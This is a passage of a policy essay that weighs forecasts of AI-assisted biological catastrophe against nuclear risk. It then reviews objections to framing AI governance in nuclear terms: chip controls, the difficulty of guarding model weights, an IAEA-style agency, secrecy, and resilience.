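For the nuclear specialists, P is 0.05 and n is about 21, the number of years from the survey in spring 2024 to the start of 2045. The chance of getting through the whole period without a catastrophe is 0.95. The chance of getting through one year is the 21st root of that, or about 0.9976. The yearly risk is about 0.24%, or roughly one in 410.

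| Respondents | Event | Estimate | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and biosecurity experts | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% in 2028 | 0.3% |
| The same, if AI matched the top virology team | Same | 1.5% in 2028 | 1.5% |
| AI experts, with protective measures | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 12% in five years | 2.5% |
| AI experts, without further measures | Same | 21% in five years | 4.6% |
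| Nuclear specialists | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | 5% by 2045 | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | Same | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |
| The public | Same | 10% by 2045 | 0.5% |

### Why the yearly rates don't settle the ranking

Going by the table, a human-caused epidemic looks slightly more likely than a nuclear catastrophe, at 0.3% a year compared with the specialists' estimate of 0.24%. But the nuclear event has to kill 100 times as many people to count.

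The same survey answers can support ranking either biological or nuclear risk higher, depending on what share of epidemics that kill 100,000 people go on to kill 10 million. The published results don't show how large forecasters expected an epidemic to become, so the shares used here are invented. If the share were one in ten, the yearly rate of epidemics that kill 10 million would be 0.03%, an eighth of the nuclear specialists' figure. If it were half, the rate would be 0.15%, still lower. But if AI had raised the yearly rate of epidemics that kill 100,000 to 1.5%, a share of half would give 0.75%, about three times the nuclear figure.

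Forecasts for different time spans, such as one for 2028 and an average up to 2045, are also hard to compare because the risk from AI is unlikely to stay constant. In the institute's 2026 survey, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If AI progressed slowly, they put it at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050, or about 0.02% a year until 2030 and 0.05% a year for the next two decades. If AI progressed rapidly, they put it at 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050.

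The nuclear forecasts also cover the risk of nuclear war from any cause. They don't separate out the risk that AI adds, which is the part AI companies could do something about.

The institute's 2022 tournament asked forecasters about both risks using the same threshold, a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing one by 2100 and engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance. Nuclear specialists gave nuclear weapons 8%, and biological specialists gave engineered pathogens 3%. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that every group of participants ranked biological risk below both nuclear and AI risk.

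The tournament's forecasts are the best direct evidence on the ranking, and they favor treating nuclear war as the greater danger among the largest catastrophes. An epidemic that killed 20 million people would have been far too small to count. But only seven biological specialists answered the final survey, and the tournament ended in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants had seen little of what chatbots could do.

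### How far to trust the forecasts

Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened, but there is no publicly known AI-enabled biological attack. Even for biological weapons in general, participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed about whether to count failed and suspected attacks. Most counted only confirmed successes, which gave them a starting rate of zero for most of the questions.

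Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that were settled within about six months, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of their accuracy over decades. Forecasts from different surveys are also sometimes inconsistent. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. Two years later, a smaller group gave only a 1% chance that they would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, so the far worse event was rated more likely. The extra five years can't explain the difference, though the war in Ukraine was newer in 2022 and may have made people more pessimistic.

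Experts tend to estimate higher risks than superforecasters. In 2024, their estimate for nuclear catastrophe was five times as high. In 2022, experts put the chance that an engineered pathogen would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 1%, while superforecasters put it at 0.01%. The two groups agree much more closely on how AI affects biological risk. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but both groups relied on the same limited evidence, so they could easily both be wrong.

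Past accuracy doesn't clearly show which group to trust. Superforecasters came closer to the success rates in the Active Site trial, but they and the public underestimated AI progress the most in the 18 months of forecasts reviewed in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

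Todd chose which forecasts to review, and he had argued for fast progress himself. But he also reports his own misses, including a prediction that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

Forecasters greatly underestimated how quickly models would improve, but they overestimated how much models would help beginners in the laboratory. The first error therefore does not mean that they also underestimated the biological danger. Todd found that real-world effects have lagged behind ability in the economy too, where most forecasters correctly expected little effect on output or employment so far.

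These two errors bias the 0.3% estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the first Active Site survey, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

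## Objections to describing AI risk in nuclear terms

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons may mean that the danger is as serious, that the technology must not spread, or that the world needs the same kind of institutions to control it. An objection can refute one of these claims without refuting the others.

### Ranking AI beside nuclear war

The best-known comparison of AI with nuclear risk is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 30, 2023. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and hundreds of others signed it, calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." The Center said the statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared that concern.

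Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI called reducing that risk a priority alongside nuclear war, but they didn't compare the probabilities or death tolls. They also didn't specify how AI might cause extinction, and they listed pandemics separately. Someone could therefore sign without believing that AI help with biological weapons is as dangerous as nuclear war. The headline of the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was stronger than the statement, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War."

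The best argument for the ranking is that a small chance of losing much of humanity deserves serious attention, as nearly everyone accepts about nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted AI researchers to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before anyone built a bomb. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament ranked both AI risk and nuclear risk above biological risk.

One objection is that Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons do, while nothing similar has shown that AI could end humanity. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation*, Röhrlich reports this argument but thinks people exaggerate how far the bombings persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The lack of a precedent is a good reason to be less sure how large the AI risk is, but a weaker reason to give it low priority, since early warnings are meant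 to prompt action before a disaster.

*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, objects that comparing AI to nuclear weapons encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison, because AI may cause harm through slow, uncertain disruption of many systems at once. Nuclear winter fits the paper's examples, such as disinformation and political polarization, better than it fits a biological attack, which could begin with one deliberate release. The objection applies more to the press release than to the statement, because the signatories also named pandemics, which do their damage over months.

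*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that AI companies' leaders compare AI with nuclear dangers, yet the companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Society normally makes that decision for dangerous technologies. The comparison may still be accurate, but anyone who believes it should want outsiders to set the limits. Amodei's June 2026 plan for mandatory testing is a partial step toward that.

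### One label for very different weapons

The term "weapons of mass destruction" groups nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together, and AI companies often use a similar term, CBRN. Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that these weapons differ greatly in how many people they kill, how hard they are to acquire and how well people can protect themselves. Chemical weapons, for example, do limited damage over small areas, while a single nuclear weapon can destroy a city.

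Enemark (2011) wanted to abandon the term "weapons of mass destruction" in *Farewell to WMD* because it is technically misleading and easy for politicians to exploit. He argued that it hides how much worse nuclear weapons are and exaggerates the power of chemical ones. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky pointed out in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* that the law also treats these weapons differently. A worldwide norm forbids even possessing biological and chemical weapons, while five countries may legally keep nuclear ones.

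The same confusion appears in writing about AI. MIT Technology Review Japan headlined its article on AI and biological weapons with the 40,000 toxic molecules that a drug-discovery system can generate in six hours. Toxic molecules can't reproduce or spread between people, so the number doesn't indicate the risk of a pandemic.

OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted part of this criticism by separating nuclear weapons from biological ones, but they still group biological weapons with chemical ones. This grouping is sensible for safeguards, because one team can write rules against both kinds of request, but less so for estimating danger. Anthropic judges new weapons by whether they could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19, which a chemical attack would be very unlikely to do.

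### Treating chips like uranium

In January 2026, as the US government moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, Amodei called such sales "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In his June essay, he wrote that AI would reshape geopolitics as nuclear weapons had, "but potentially even more so." He wanted democracies to share chips and chipmaking machines among themselves and deny them to adversaries.

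Chips are more like uranium than a finished bomb, because they aren't weapons themselves. Klyman and Piliero (2024), who criticize the nuclear analogy, acknowledge in *AI and the A-bomb* that both technologies require scarce physical inputs that few countries can produce. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. In Senate testimony giving Anthropic's view, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States could control in keeping China from catching up.

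Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reply in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that chips are much harder to withhold than uranium. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies can learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. They also argue that even an old, crude nuclear bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, so an old model has no comparable effect.

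If the value of chips rises gradually with their number, that also supports chip controls, because stopping only some of the chips is still useful. A policy that kept four-fifths of the chips from a rival would leave that rival much weaker, whereas a nuclear policy that let through enough uranium for one bomb would have failed. Chip controls can therefore be justified even if some chips get through, but the case for them needs a milder comparison than Amodei's with North Korea.

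Chip controls do much less to prevent biological misuse. They are meant to slow a rival state, which needs very large numbers of chips to train the best models. A lone attacker needs only access to a model that someone else has trained, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The controls might still help a little if a shortage of chips delayed a developer's release of open-weight models.

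### Why a model is harder to guard than uranium

Unlike someone who steals uranium, someone who copies a model's files leaves the original in place and can give copies to everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance (an invented figure) of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. One leak could be enough to make a model available to anyone with suitable hardware. Developers can also publish a model deliberately, and a rival can train its own model on a closed model's answers.

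In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to uranium, which made nuclear controls at least somewhat enforceable. The techniques for building models are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A defense that relies on a single chokepoint also fails suddenly, for example if someone finds a much cheaper way to train models.

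Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a few months could still help if defenders used them well. But biological defenses, such as the new US policy on DNA screening, take longer to put in place.

AI also has no clear line between civilian and dangerous uses. Klyman and Piliero write that a country can run a nuclear power plant without enriching uranium to bomb grade, while the same AI system can help make new medicines or poisons. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, thinks this contrast is too simple. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disputes about where the line was, and governments settled on one through years of political and technical negotiation. So AI's blurred line isn't a reason to give up on setting limits. But nuclear negotiators could at least express a limit as a level of enrichment, and nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous an AI's answer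 to a biology question is.

Horowitz and Kahn add that AI is only one of several things that could help a country build terrible weapons. Having more physics PhDs is another, and governments don't regulate degrees as they do weapons. Comparing AI to PhDs works better for states than for individuals, because a PhD takes years and supervisors get to know their students, while millions of strangers can consult a model at once.

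These objections rule out a policy of permanently denying access, like the one for bomb-grade uranium, but companies could still keep the most capable biological models on their own servers and vet users. Those measures only need to make access harder for a while.

### An agency like the IAEA

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI and could set up a body similar to the IAEA to coordinate the work (AFP, *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation*, 2026). He had cited the agency as a precedent before the US Senate in 2023, and Hassabis has also pointed to it as a model. The IAEA is an attractive model because it combines setting safety standards, inspecting sites and helping countries use nuclear technology peacefully, and does so for governments that don't trust one another.

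For the chapter *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the IAEA as a model for governing AI, but most of these also stress its limits. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and changes faster than institutions do. Private companies lead AI development, and governments don't agree about the danger.

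Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear system an export cartel. Its members supply nuclear material for power plants and refuse it to countries that want weapons. This works only because outsiders can't easily get the material elsewhere. Horowitz and Kahn prefer, as models for AI, bodies that manage technologies already in wide use, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. NIPP, a US defense think tank, calls it a "category error" to apply arms control, which counts and caps weapons, to a general-purpose technology (NIPP 2026).

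Some researchers are more hopeful about verification. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker, who studied successes and failures in verifying nuclear treaties. Baker argued that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than what inspectors have already managed, if they focus on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Data centers are easier to find because they are large and use a lot of power. But chips aren't radioactive, so stray ones are harder to detect than uranium, and an inspector who found a data center would still need to determine what it was computing.

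Time may be a bigger problem, since Röhrlich notes that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build after the Second World War. Anthropic has written that earlier systems for verifying treaties took decades to build and that "we don't have that long," according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The politics are also unfavorable. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) concluded from the New Delhi summit that the United States might support voluntary cooperation but opposed formal global structures for governing AI.

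The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning for Amodei's version. The United States proposed the plan in 1946, and it would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Amodei wants to deny chips to adversaries while inviting the rest of the world to join a coalition of democracies on the coalition's terms. China could easily see that offer as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. According to the same study, the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to limit the number of nuclear states.

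Altman's proposed agency could conflict with his own views on who should control AI. The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation* quotes him as favoring "democratisation of AI" and warning against concentrating it in one company or country. An agency could set common safety standards without concentrating control. But if it decided who could have the best models, as the nuclear system decides who can have bomb-grade material, it would create much of the concentration he warns against.

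Hatz replies to these objections that an analogy can be useful without being close. It can show what won't work, as the Baruch Plan does, and make ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. It also supplies concepts. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, adapts nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," in which great powers might sabotage one another's AI projects rather than let one side dominate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concedes that no historical analogy is perfect, but keeps the nuclear one partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence.

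This is a convincing defense of scholars who spend a chapter on the differences, but a weak one of an executive who makes the comparison in one sentence of an interview, because listeners hear the similarity and none of the qualifications.

Smaller versions of the institutional proposal withstand the objections better. IFP, the think tank that helped organize the June letter on DNA screening, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways of verifying them. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to commit formally to human control over any decision to use the weapons. He also suggests automated "firebreaks" in command systems to prevent AI from setting off steps toward nuclear war. The objections to the analogy don't apply to his proposals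 because they concern AI inside nuclear forces.

Nuclear power plants may offer a better model than nuclear weapons. Some works in Hatz's review recommend a rule from the nuclear power industry that requires operators to show that risks are below a set limit before they proceed. A national regulator could apply such a rule to AI developers without a treaty, and this would address the complaint that companies choose their own limits. The rule resembles the aviation model that Amodei now prefers. For biological misuse, developers would find it hard to prove that a risk is low because today's tests are so uncertain.

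### Secrecy and open research

Fear of nuclear weapons led governments to classify much scientific research, and the same could happen to AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments would need to license models and restrict open-weight releases to enforce real limits on the spread of AI. They might eventually control what researchers can publish. AI is also unlikely to be the last powerful digital technology, and each new one could bring further controls, whereas nuclear controls didn't need rebuilding every few years.

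Critics of the nuclear comparison rely mainly on the precedent of encryption. The US government limited exports of encryption software because it could help criminals hide, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The episode shows that governments can badly misjudge a dual-use technology. It is less useful for judging biological risks, because no misuse of encryption software could by itself start an epidemic.

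Secrecy also has a mixed record in nuclear research. According to Hatz, the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed had limited or ambiguous success, and Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose work she reviews, argue that secrecy can damage an organization's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires. This is a good argument against hiding AI safety research, but a weaker one against withholding a small number of dangerous biological details, which few people need.

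The danger of excessive secrecy comes from treating AI models as material that must not spread, not from ranking AI risk beside nuclear war. The Statement on AI Risk, which makes that comparison, was meant to open up discussion.

### Resilience and neglected biological dangers

Kapoor and Narayanan favor making society harder to harm, which they call resilience. For biology, they recommend screening synthetic DNA orders better, tracking dangerous materials more closely, and having trusted experts look for gaps in these controls. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

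The critics' best evidence comes from computer security, where automated tools have long been better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Those tools were free to everyone, and they helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems and could fix the flaws they found. Defense is much harder in biology, for the reasons Amodei gives for ranking biological misuse above cyberattacks. In a footnote to his June essay, he adds that severe biological risks may need stricter rules than those he now proposes.

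Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience requires many parts of government to work well together, which the US government often fails to do. The late and partial policy on DNA screening is evidence of this. It also weakens their proposal, because resilience protects people only if the defenses are built. A society can build resilience and limit access at the same time, and it has more reason to limit access while its defenses are weak.

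A related objection is that dramatic scenarios draw attention away from more ordinary dangers. Arnold and Mauroni argue that nightmare scenarios distort policy on unconventional weapons. The more ordinary dangers include natural pandemics, which have killed many millions of people, laboratory accidents, which need no attacker, and state programs, which Hersman and Nelson think the field neglects. It is hard to test whether fear of AI has reduced spending on any of these. That fear may also help, since the signatories of the June letter used concern about AI to ask for a DNA rule that biosecurity specialists had long wanted.

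How much is lost depends on the remedy that people choose:

| Measure | Attacker using AI | Natural pandemic | Laboratory accident | State program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers | Helps | No help | No help | Limited help |
| Chip export controls | Little help | No help | No help | Limited help |
| Synthesis screening | Helps | No help | No help | Limited help |
| Early detection of outbreaks | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
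| Vaccines and air purification | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Measures that restrict access are the closest to nuclear controls, but they do nothing about a natural outbreak. A government that heard only the nuclear comparison might fund only the measures in the top three rows of the table. Amodei and Altman have both asked for measures from the bottom two rows as well, so their warnings needn't detract from ordinary pandemic work.
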